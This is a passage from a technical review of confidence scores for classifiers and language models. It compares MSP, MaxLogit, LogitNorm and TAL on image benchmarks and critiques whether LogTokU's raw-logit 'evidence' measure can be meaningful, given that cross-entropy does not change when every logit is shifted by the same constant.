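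MaxLogit beats MSP on the combined task partly because the test contains as many unfamiliar pictures as familiar ones. The network is 76% accurate, so only about one in five of the pictures it should reject is a familiar one it misclassified, and the rest are unfamiliar. The combined AUROC is a weighted average over these two groups, so one can calculate it for other mixtures. MSP would overtake MaxLogit if textures made up less than about 38% of all inputs, or WILDS pictures less than about 26%. Xia and Bouganis also found that the best score depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, which a user rarely knows in advance.

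On CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, the same paper's results show a cost of LogitNorm. The table gives AUROC for wrong labels first and the combined task second:

| Network | MSP, ordinary training | LogitNorm | TAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 84.1 / 84.0 | 79.7 / 87.8 | 85.4 / 87.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.5 / 87.2 | 82.7 / 92.0 | 88.4 / 89.2 |
| DenseNet | 85.8 / 87.6 | 78.9 / 89.5 | 86.5 / 88.7 |

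LogitNorm lowers the AUROC for wrong labels by four to seven points. The paper concludes that LogitNorm is unsatisfactory for this kind of task, yet its combined AUROC is higher than TAL's on two of the three networks. Again, the equal mixture favours methods that are good at finding unfamiliar pictures.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100, replacing a fixed length with a variable one raised AUROC from 83.6% to 85.6% for wrong labels and from 86.7% to 88.9% for the combined task, with the cross-entropy term included in each case.

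### Raw logits in language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Unlike an image in a single-label test, a sentence often has several good continuations.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that token probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is reliable. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most likely name had a probability of only 0.377 because the model had learned many presidents' names and the probability was split among them. They claim that softmax discards the strength of evidence needed to distinguish a model that has learned several correct answers from one that has learned none.

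Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits α₁, …, α_K as amounts of evidence. With α₀ as their sum, it computes two kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatoric uncertainty, AU = Σₖ (αₖ / α₀) · [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)], measures how evenly the evidence is spread. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm.
- Epistemic uncertainty, EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1), is high when there is little evidence for any token.

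The reliability of a token is 1 / (AU × EU), and the reliability of a response is the average over its least reliable tokens. Two made-up cases with K = 3 show how the score works:

| Top three logits | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 1.08 | 0.048 | 19.4 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.95 | 0.333 | 3.2 |

If every other logit in the vocabulary also differs by 18 between the two cases, the softmax probabilities are identical. LogTokU's reliability score is still about six times as high for the first case.

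Ma and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic comparison with reference answers decided which responses were correct. AUROC measures how well each score separates correct from incorrect responses:

| Model | Probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 61.4 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 68.4 | 72.5 | 79.8 |
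| LLaMA-2 70B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 66.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 64.8 | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 61.2 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

LogTokU scores highest on all six models, beating entropy by 2.4 to 7.5 points. It also beats methods that ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

In a second test, models labelled the emotions in tweets, and EU determined whether to add a second label. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. LogTokU scored highest on every model, with 86.2% against 74.9% for entropy on LLaMA-2 13B. However, the probability baseline based this decision on the probability of the *first* label. Using the second label's probability would have tested more directly what softmax can offer.

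#### Does the level of the logits measure evidence?

The results are encouraging, but the explanation has a serious problem because next-token training uses cross-entropy, which does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12. They reply that cross-entropy can be split into a loss that treats logits as evidence and a remainder that constrains their scale.

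Splitting the loss into an evidence part and a remainder does not solve the problem, because changes in the two parts cancel. If the first token is correct, the evidence part is 0.644 for logits (20, 18) and 0.660 for (30, 28). The remainder falls by the same 0.016, so the total loss stays at 0.127. The gradient for each logit is also the same for both pairs, since it depends only on the probabilities. The loss therefore does not reward generally higher logits for text that resembles more of the training data.

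Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen a question either 3 or 3,000 times, with the answers a, b and c equally common. They say normalization makes the two cases look the same. But more training examples can also lower the logits of all other tokens, and softmax preserves that change. After 3,000 examples, each answer might have a probability of 0.33. After three, each might have 0.20, with the remaining 0.40 spread over thousands of other tokens. The largest probability is low in both cases, but the top three add up to 0.99 after 3,000 examples and 0.60 after three.

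The feature norm also probably doesn't encode the strength of evidence. LLaMA models rescale the feature vector just before the output layer, then multiply each feature by a learned weight. With 4,096 features, every vector has a length of about 64 before that multiplication, whether the text is common or rare. A large logit must therefore come mainly from the vector's direction.

The offset can still vary with that direction. Developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which need not preserve the sum of the output weights, so the average logit may differ from one token to the next. That average could be related to reliability even though the loss does not reward this. One test would be to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary before computing LogTokU. If LogTokU kept its lead, the useful information would have been in the probabilities. A second test would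 be to compute entropy from the same K tokens, since leaving out the tail may explain part of the lead, as it did for LogitGap.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to models whose logits are not public. It trains a second, accessible model to reproduce a closed model's responses, then treats the second model's largest logits as evidence. But two models can give identical probabilities with different logit offsets, so even a perfect imitation of the closed model's responses would not recover the level of its logits.
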